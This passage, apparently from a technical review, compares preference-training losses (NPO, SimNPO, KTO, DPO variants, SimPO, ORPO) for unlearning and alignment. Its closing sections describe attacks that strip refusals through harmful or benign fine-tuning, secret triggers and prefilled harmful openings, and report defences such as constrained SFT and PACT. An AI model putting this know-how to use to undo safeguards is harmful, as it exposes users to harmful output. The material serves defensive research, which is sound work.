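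*Forget quality* compares the two models. For each question about a removed author, researchers divide the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a correct one, adjusting for length. They then run a statistical test of whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. The score is the test's p-value, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so it is zero if any of the nine is zero.

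Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality on the 1% task after six steps and then collapsed. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. When the retain loss was weighted 5 to 12 times as heavily as the NPO term, this method also exceeded 0.05 on the tasks of forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55.

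They also tried DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. This provides a response for the model to learn, but the model then gave it to common-sense questions as well.

Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forget quality, but it had fallen again by a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact. The model would then behave roughly like the one trained without the data to be forgotten, which gives fluent but wrong answers.

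Most of their results appear only in graphs, but Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, repeated the comparison and printed the scores. In this table, NPO and SimNPO (their own method) both include a retain loss:

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | Below $10^{-15}$ | 0.00 |
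| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | Below $10^{-14}$ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The combined utility score understates how much NPO damaged the model. One of its nine components measures how much of the correct wording appears in answers about the authors the model was supposed to remember. On the 5% task, NPO cut this component from 0.98 to 0.47, but the combined score stayed higher because the scores on real authors and general facts hardly changed.

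### Does the reference model misdirect the effort?

Fan and colleagues object that NPO measures forgetting by how far an answer's log-probability has fallen from its starting value. Suppose the model has memorised one answer well, with a log-probability of −5, and another poorly, with −50. If both fall by the same amount, for instance to −35 and −80, NPO gives them equal weight, even though the first may still be too likely and the second hardly needed to fall. Length causes a similar problem, since long answers can lose more log-probability in total. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set, against 0.81 on the longer half.

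They also point out that every weight is 1 at the start, so NPO begins as gradient ascent and can damage the model before the weights fall. Constrained SFT has the same weakness. Even with a warmup over the whole first pass through the data, NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early passes.

SimNPO replaces the log-ratio with the policy's own average log-probability per token. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, the weight becomes

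$$w' = \frac{2\,\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}$$

With β = 2.5, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 90% gets about nine times the weight of an equally long one at 30%, so from the first step, training focuses on answers the model is still likely to produce.

The evidence that SimNPO forgets better than NPO is weak. A forget quality above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference from the ideal model, so 0.99 is not clearly better than 0.79. The gain in utility on the 10% task is more convincing. But *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, got the opposite ranking on forgetting when it had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a 3-billion-parameter model's answers on the 5% task. NPO scored 0.74 and SimNPO 1.74, where lower is better. SimNPO did better on the retained answers, which would be consistent with it having changed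 the model less. Results are also hard to compare because, as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) notes, researchers have implemented NPO differently for different benchmarks.

NPO and SimNPO both damage a model's general knowledge when the target is a whole field rather than a list of facts. Fan and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology from a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 65% to 26% with either method, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 59% to 44% with NPO and to 48% with SimNPO. A method that scrambles the internal representations in three layers cut accuracy on the hazardous questions to 32% and kept MMLU accuracy at 57%.

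### Gone or only suppressed?

The NPO loss depends on the probability of particular responses to particular prompts. A model can lower those probabilities by losing the knowledge or by learning not to express it, and the loss is the same either way.

Several results suggest that much of the knowledge remains after unlearning. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and other methods almost never repeated the forbidden text, yet decoders trained to read their hidden states recovered much of it word for word. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set again, and those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered the answers. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), this happens because unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which a model's representations vary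 most, and relearning restores those directions first.

Retraining on the forget set is a questionable test, though, because it can teach the model the facts again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, and they warn that current tests may overstate or understate success. A fairer test retrains the model on harmless data other than the forget set. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) did this with a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning, and the model's score on the supposedly forgotten facts still rose to 58%.

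*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes NPO as erasure, but by a narrower standard. Under that standard, an answer is erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it. That may be enough for a company that serves a model and controls its weights, but it is much less reassuring if the company publishes them.

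The restraint that keeps an NPO model usable may also limit how much it forgets. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does. Gradient ascent does not guarantee deletion either. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that methods based on it often suppress knowledge that later comes back.

### Single responses marked good or bad

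Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, with no second answer to the same prompt for comparison. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each response with a baseline. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly.

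The baseline is $z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Subtracting it shows whether a response has gained more probability than the policy's typical output has. The value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta z_0\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\[2ex] \lambda_U\, \sigma\!\left(\beta z_0 - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

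and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good response and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one.

With β = 0.1, both weights equal to 1 and a baseline of 4, a good response with a log-ratio of 12 has a value of σ(0.8), or 0.69, and a loss of 0.31. A bad response with a log-ratio of 1 has a value of σ(0.3), or 0.57, and a loss of 0.43. Both losses started at 0.5. The bad response's loss fell even though the response became more probable, because its log-ratio rose less than the baseline did. A good response with a log-ratio of 4, equal to the baseline, would still have a loss of 0.5.

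Sampling fresh responses to measure the KL would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the training batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the four mismatched pairs in a batch have log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the baseline for all four examples is 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, because the mismatched responses are not sampled from the policy. They suggest setting the baseline to zero when the model has already had SFT on the same good responses, because the estimate then stays close to zero.

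Training treats the baseline as a constant, so KTO has no gradient that reduces the KL. The baseline changes only how much each example counts.

The two λ weights let a developer correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the good examples count, in total, for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With 1,000 good responses, 10,000 bad ones and a $\lambda_U$ of 1, $\lambda_D$ should be 10 to 15. Loss aversion, which inspired the method, would instead favour the bad examples, and they suggest doing so for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

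### What KTO does with disagreement

KTO's gradient for an example is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is β times the gap between the log-ratio and the baseline. The gradient is largest when the gap is zero and shrinks as the gap grows in either direction. When $u$ is −3 for a good response, KTO gives that response 18% of its starting weight, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −3 nearly twice its starting weight. Examples that the model gets badly wrong therefore have little effect on training under KTO, which helps if the labels are mistaken and hurts if the examples are merely difficult.

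When raters disagree, DPO's loss has a minimum at a finite log-ratio, but KTO's does not. Suppose 60% of users approve of a response. With equal weights on approval and disapproval, the average KTO loss keeps falling as the response's log-ratio rises, and only the shrinking gradient slows the rise. If we put a logarithm around σ, as in DPO, the loss has a minimum where $u$, the argument of σ, is about 0.4. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested such a version, and it scored 42.5% on GSM8K, against 53.5% for standard KTO. Fitting the exact level of approval seems to have mattered less than ignoring outliers.

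The KTO paper presents the same property as an advantage when the reference model strongly favours an unpopular answer. DPO's best policy may then still favour that answer, while a KTO update with equal weights always moves towards the answer that the majority prefers.

### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad response to compare the methods on the same data. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B-SFT after one pass through UltraFeedback. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

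| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, baseline fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |

KTO won clearly on three of the four, even with half the data and no pairs. It kept most of its lead on GSM8K without the baseline, so the shape of the loss probably matters more than the KL estimate.

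Across seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, the advantage was less consistent. KTO without prior SFT beat DPO without prior SFT on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. But DPO normally follows SFT, and the DPO models trained without it rambled. When both methods followed SFT, they performed about equally well, and they did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, with 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own 73% of the time and DPO's 62% of the time.

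KTO also worked even with very unbalanced data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers had thrown away 90% of the good responses. With good responses only, KTO at β = 0.01 had almost the same average score as SFT (29.6 against 29.7), as expected when the reference model has so little influence.

In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU unlearning experiments, neither DPO nor a modified KTO passed the 0.05 threshold on the 5% task. Their version of KTO was the NPO loss plus a baseline estimated from "I don't know" answers. A positive baseline makes the gradient fade sooner, which may be why this version forgot less than NPO.

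*SLIME* (2026) only repeats the original finding that KTO matches or exceeds DPO. Other later work uses KTO where it fits naturally, on tasks where a program can mark a single attempt right or wrong. *Step-KTO* (2025) applies it to mathematical reasoning, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to code. For data that already come in pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better if the preferences are consistent and have little noise, and KTO to do better if they are noisy or inconsistent.

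The four losses differ in what they compare and in when they stop pushing:

| Loss | Data needed | What it compares | When the gradient fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | The log-ratios of the two responses | The preferred response's log-ratio is far above the other's |
| NPO | Bad responses | The response's log-ratio with zero | The response is far less probable than under the reference model |
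| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | The response's log-ratio with an estimate of the KL | The log-ratio is far from the baseline, in either direction |
| Constrained SFT | Good responses | Each token's log-ratio with zero | The token is far more probable than under the reference model |

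## Which reference model should a loss use, and can it do without one?

All four of these losses measure progress from the reference model's probabilities, so a poor reference model gives them a poor starting point. In the earlier DPO example, training narrowed the rejected answer's lead in log-probability from 10 to 5. DPO counts this as a gain of 5, although the model still prefers the rejected answer. With β = 1, the pair's gradient weight has by then dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair contributes little to further training. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.38.

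### How often the ranking stays wrong

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares log-ratios. Well-known models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on most of the common preference datasets. On one dataset, the DPO models Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B each ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. Length explains part of this, because preferred responses are usually longer and a longer response has a lower total probability. Averaging log-probabilities per token raised the two models' scores to 54% and 53%.

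Chen and colleagues calculate that a model that optimised the DPO objective exactly on the same data would rank pairs far better, typically getting about 99% of them right.

Real training stops well short of that optimum. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly had switched to the right order. The loss had fallen mainly because margins grew on pairs that were already in the right order. If $c$ is the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to

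$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.31 for a gap of 10 and to 0.007 for a gap of 50.

A wrong ranking may not do much harm, because a model will almost never write either of two particular long responses word for word. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but once the weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

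### Ignoring the reference where it is wrong

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, propose to use the reference model only on pairs that it ranks correctly. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the trained model's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gap under the reference model. DPO uses $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Their method, HyPO, replaces a negative reference gap with zero:

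$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big)\Big]$$

With HyPO, the pair above counts as −5 instead of +5. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.62 rather than 0.38, so it has more influence on training. The optimal gap for such a pair also changes to the one that would be right if the reference model had given both answers the same probability. HyPO therefore no longer matches the RLHF objective exactly, and it allows more movement away from the reference model.

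In a direct comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with identical settings, HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of comparisons with DPO. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also depends on a reference model that had already had preference training and a fixed extra margin of 10 that the trained model must reach. On AlpacaEval 2, the complete method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points for the Llama models, and the clipped reference gap alone accounted for about 4.7 of those points.

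Some of the gain may also come from longer answers. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the complete method raised the raw win rate from 31.4% to 47.9%, but the length-adjusted rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%. HyPO uses total log-probabilities, so the reference model can appear to rank a pair wrongly just because the preferred response is longer.

Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the wrong response than DPO would.

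### Weaker constraints and stronger references

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and reduce β, which lets the model move further from the reference model on every pair. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with a range of β values. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

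| β | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B, win rate | Tulu-2-7B, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Unusable output | 68.0% |

The usual β of 0.1 constrained both models too tightly, but the best value was close to values at which the models failed. At β = 0.005, both models had their best ranking accuracy, yet one performed worse than at 0.1 and the other broke down. A weak constraint also concentrated the change in a few tokens. Among common tokens, the marker that ends a response lost the most probability, and the models wrote longer answers as β fell.

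Liu and colleagues tested whether a stronger reference model helps, using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.6% and 34.4% on their own. The table shows the best result for each combination.

| Model in training | Its own copy as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

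"Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization" concludes that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model in training. Mistral did best with another Mistral model, and Tulu-2, which is built on Llama 2, did best with a Llama model. Four combinations are weak evidence for a general rule, and Tulu's gain of 0.7 points is about the size of the sampling error on the benchmark. Tulu and its best reference also split text into different tokens, but DPO can still pair them because it needs only the total log-probability of each response.

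Mistral's gain is larger, but it may come more from imitating the reference than from learning the preferences. When the reference is a different model from the one being trained, margins don't start at zero. If the reference gives a preferred response a lead of 20 in log-probability over the rejected one, and the model in training gives it a lead of 5, the pair's margin starts at −15β. With β = 1, which worked best here, the gradient stays near full strength until the model's lead approaches 20. The reference therefore acts as a target as well as a limit, and the trained Mistral model ended up almost exactly as good as its reference.

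### References that move

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during training. Their method, Trust Region DPO, comes in two versions. The hard version replaces the reference with a copy of the current model every τ steps. The soft version blends the two sets of weights after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

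*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the need for updates by a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the DPO loss. DPO has no such term. What happens is that the weights of pairs with large margins fade, and a new reference sets every margin back to zero and every weight back to 0.5. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

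| Loss | Fixed reference | Soft update, α = 0.8 | Hard update, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The fixed-reference scores came from another team's earlier experiments. When Yuan and colleagues later compared the two methods, Trust Region DPO still beat DPO, by 7.5 points with a Llama model and by 2.3 with a Mistral model.

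In the soft version with α = 0.8, the reference is almost the same as the current model. If every step moves the weights by the same amount, the reference trails the model by a quarter of a step. Margins then stay close to zero and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5, which would explain why DPO and IPO, whose losses differ mainly at large margins, give such similar results. Because the weights barely vary, the loss is also nearly the unweighted one that produced gibberish in the original DPO experiments. A low learning rate and a short run must be the main reasons the model stays usable.

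As with Proximal SFT and SPIN, a moving reference limits how far the model moves in each stage of training, but not how far it ends up from the original. On a dialogue task, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that their models were better than ordinary DPO models at the same KL divergence from the original, and that quality peaked at a larger divergence. Their method therefore suits a developer who wants better answers more than one who wants to keep the original model's behaviour.

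### Several references, or an estimated one

A developer with several good models can penalise divergence from all of them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution for a weighted sum of reverse-KL penalties. It is the usual formula for the optimal policy, with the single reference replaced by a weighted geometric mean:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}$$

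where the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. In DPO, this amounts to averaging the reference models' log-probabilities.

With a geometric mean, a very low probability under any one reference sharply lowers the combined probability. If one model gives a response a probability of 50% and another gives it 0.01%, their equally weighted geometric mean is 0.7% before rescaling, while the ordinary average is 25%. An earlier approximation used the harmonic mean, which is even lower, at 0.02%. Forward-KL penalties would lead to the ordinary average instead, so the choice of divergence determines whether a response must be likely under every reference or only one.

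Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, start from the observation that whoever wrote the preferred responses in a dataset is usually a better model to stay near than the one in training. The probabilities of that "winning policy" are unknown, and so are those of the policy behind the rejected responses. But the loss needs only the ratio between them, and a classifier can estimate that. They train a network $d$ to output the probability that a response came from the preferred set, and replace DPO's reference gap with

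$$\log \frac{d(x,y_w)}{1-d(x,y_w)} - \log \frac{d(x,y_l)}{1-d(x,y_l)}$$

If the classifier gives the preferred response 90% and the rejected one 20%, this gap is 2.2 + 1.4 = 3.6. The gap is positive whenever the classifier ranks the pair correctly, so the problem that HyPO corrects arises only when it ranks the pair incorrectly.

With log-probabilities averaged per token, IRPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO in all four of the paper's settings, by 2.3 to 5.7 points. It beat SimPO, a loss without a reference model, in only one. On Arena-Hard with style correction, it clearly beat DPO in one setting, tied in one and lost in two. Jang and colleagues still argue for using IRPO because it has one hyperparameter to tune besides the learning rate, while SimPO has two. However, IRPO replaces the reference model with a classifier, which was just as large in the Mistral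 experiments.

### SimPO and ORPO

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. For a pair with lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

The constant γ is a target margin, the same for every pair. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −118, and the rejected one has 80 tokens and a log-probability of −113. The averages per token are −1.18 and −1.41, so SimPO scores the preferred response higher even though its total probability is lower. With β = 2, its lead is 0.46, which is still below the target if γ = 1.

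*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents this as an advantage over DPO, because the ranking that SimPO trains matches the model's likelihoods when it generates text. The match is imperfect because SimPO averages the log-likelihood over the response's length, while ordinary sampling follows the total. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to sample from length-averaged likelihoods.

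*ORPO* (2024) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. If $p(y)$ is the exponential of a response's average log-probability, a typical probability per token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)} \right)$$

The first term is SFT on the preferred response, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as the regulariser that replaces the reference model. The second term compares odds instead of probabilities. For the pair above, the gap is 0.32 in log-odds and 0.23 in log-probability. A smaller change in probability therefore achieves the same gap, so ORPO suppresses rejected responses less severely than a loss based on probabilities would.

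Neither formula contains the starting model. Liu and colleagues prove that a DPO loss with the reference removed corresponds to maximising reward plus a bonus for entropy, or randomness. This is equivalent to using a reference that gives every response equal probability, so it doesn't help preserve what the model already does. When they trained Mistral-7B with this loss, without length averaging or an SFT term, its best win rate was 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO. Its answers were twice as long as the DPO model's and 3.6 times as long as the original model's.

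Dropping the reference model saves memory, since a frozen 70-billion-parameter reference takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. But developers can also avoid holding the reference in memory during DPO training by computing and storing its log-probabilities beforehand. *SimPO* notes in a footnote that running the reference separately makes DPO equally memory-efficient. Trust Region DPO can't do this because its reference changes during training.

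### How much does the choice matter?

Published rankings of these methods conflict. Yuan and colleagues found SimPO ahead of DPO by 3 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their main settings. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lost to the published score of an ORPO model at β = 0.1 but beat it, 16.3% to 14.7%, with a well-chosen β.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight losses the same starting models and data, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They first had to separate ORPO from its SFT term. These are length-adjusted win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2:

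| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage, from the base model | 14.8% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

Once the model had been through SFT, the ORPO term meant to replace the reference model did more harm than good. Without that term, ORPO was restrained only by its starting point, a single pass through the data, and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which was a twelfth of the rate used for SFT.

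In the main comparison, the four losses that depend on the gap between two responses scored close together on Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model: DPO 19.0%, IPO 19.1%, ORPO 20.9% and SimPO 21.5%, with margins of error of about 2 points. The four losses that score each response separately reached 13.5% to 17.3%, although three of them use a reference model. Comparing the responses directly mattered more here than using a reference model. On an easier summarisation task, models trained with seven of the eight losses won 90% to 93% of comparisons, and with a 3-billion-parameter model the two groups of losses were hard to tell apart.

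These benchmarks measure the quality of chat answers, so a model could score well on them and still lose other abilities. Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the starting model, and the reference made a visible difference there. With a large β, DPO keeps the model close to the starting model, but models trained with odds-based losses stayed some distance from it even at the largest values. Raising β in ORPO shrinks the updates but does not pull the model back toward the starting model.

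The reference also helped when the starting model had little training. After SFT on 1% to 5% of the usual examples, DPO and IPO did better than the losses without a reference. With 10% or more, DPO and IPO lost that advantage, and all eight losses came within about 5% of their full-data scores.

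## Does staying close to the reference model preserve its behaviour?

Chat benchmarks don't measure whether a fine-tuned model still refuses dangerous requests. This matters most when a company lets customers fine-tune its models, which is the situation Qi and colleagues designed constrained SFT for. The method kept attack success low in their tests but did much worse in a rival team's. Other research explains part of the difference.

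### Refusals depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Llama-2-7B, the base model without safety training, gave harmful responses 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal once it was started, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the opening words.

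Safety training seems to have changed mainly the first few tokens of a response. On a set of harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of the chat model and the base model differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers changes the probabilities of their opening tokens most, because the chat model gives those tokens a low probability and their gradients are therefore the largest. After six updates on a set of 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

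Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the responses in a summary dataset start directly with the summary. The first updates therefore change the model's opening words sharply, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this also affects how it begins refusals. When they trained on summaries, attack success reached 22.1% within ten updates and rose little over the next 600.

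An average KL penalty can easily stay small despite such a change. In the earlier example, where the first word of a refusal becomes rare, the forward KL at that position adds only 0.02 per token to the average over a 200-token response. Constrained SFT therefore uses larger β values for the first five tokens.

### Constrained SFT in its first tests

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. The task score measures overlap with reference answers for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

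| Training data | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, constrained | Task score, SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of an assistant that always obeys | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
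| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Attack success before fine-tuning was between 0% and 1.7%, so the constraint kept most of the model's refusals. The main drawback was lower accuracy in mathematics. Accuracy before training was 25.5%, so the constraint lost about a quarter of the gain from SFT. With Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the constraint did not reduce mathematics accuracy relative to SFT, and it held attack success after training on harmful examples to 1.9%, compared with 81.6% for SFT.

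GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Somewhat harmful responses counted as failed attacks, just as refusals did, so a judge stricter about harm would give higher rates.

Qi and colleagues also gave every token the same β:

| β | Attack success after harmful examples | Summary score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
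| 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
| 2 throughout | 0.5% | 42.5 | 2.1% |
| Usual settings (0.5, then 2, then 0.1) | 4.6% | 50.1 | 37.4% |

A uniform β of 0.1 barely improved on SFT. A uniform β of 2 protected refusals best but lowered mathematics accuracy far below the 25.5% the model scored before fine-tuning. A loss that keeps a model close to its reference on each token can therefore still damage an ability that depends on many tokens fitting together.

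### A rival team's test

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* uses constrained SFT as a baseline for PACT, its method of concentrating a KL penalty on safety-related tokens. The paper fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, of which 10% are harmful and the rest come from an ordinary task, and measures attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: attack success | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: attack success | News topics: accuracy | News topics: attack success |
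|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6% | 7.0% | 87.2% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| SFT | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 45.5% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 92.8% | 20.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

On mathematics, constrained SFT lost the entire gain in accuracy and most of the refusals. The loss of accuracy was not typical, since constrained SFT did better at mathematics than ordinary SFT with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But it protected neither model well, and attacks succeeded 78.5% of the time against Llama and 42.5% against Gemma.

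Training length may explain much of the difference from the earlier results. The run on 100 harmful examples made 25 passes in batches of 64, or at most 50 updates. The PACT experiments made three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of two, or 7,500 updates. Because constrained SFT only slows training, a longer run gives harmful openings more time to become likely. The longer runs in the original experiments used harmless data, which has no harmful openings to learn.

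The tests also used different models, requests and judges. The choice of requests alone made a large difference. After training on mathematics, the same constrained Qwen model had an attack success rate of 10.9% on StrongREJECT, 30.5% on JailbreakBench and 80.0% on HarmBench.

The PACT team ran constrained SFT as a baseline it was trying to beat. It tuned PACT's penalty weight, but its description of the set-up gives neither the β values for constrained SFT nor the warmup that Qi and colleagues used. The results show that constrained SFT can fail under plausible conditions, but they are weaker evidence about how the two methods would compare if both were well tuned.

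### What PACT penalises

PACT first identifies tokens that safety training made more likely. It generates a safety-trained model's answers to harmful requests, then compares the probabilities that this model and the base model assign to each vocabulary token, averaged over all positions. The 50 tokens with the largest increases in average probability include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

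These tokens affect safety. In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, making all 50 more likely reduced attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens changed the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

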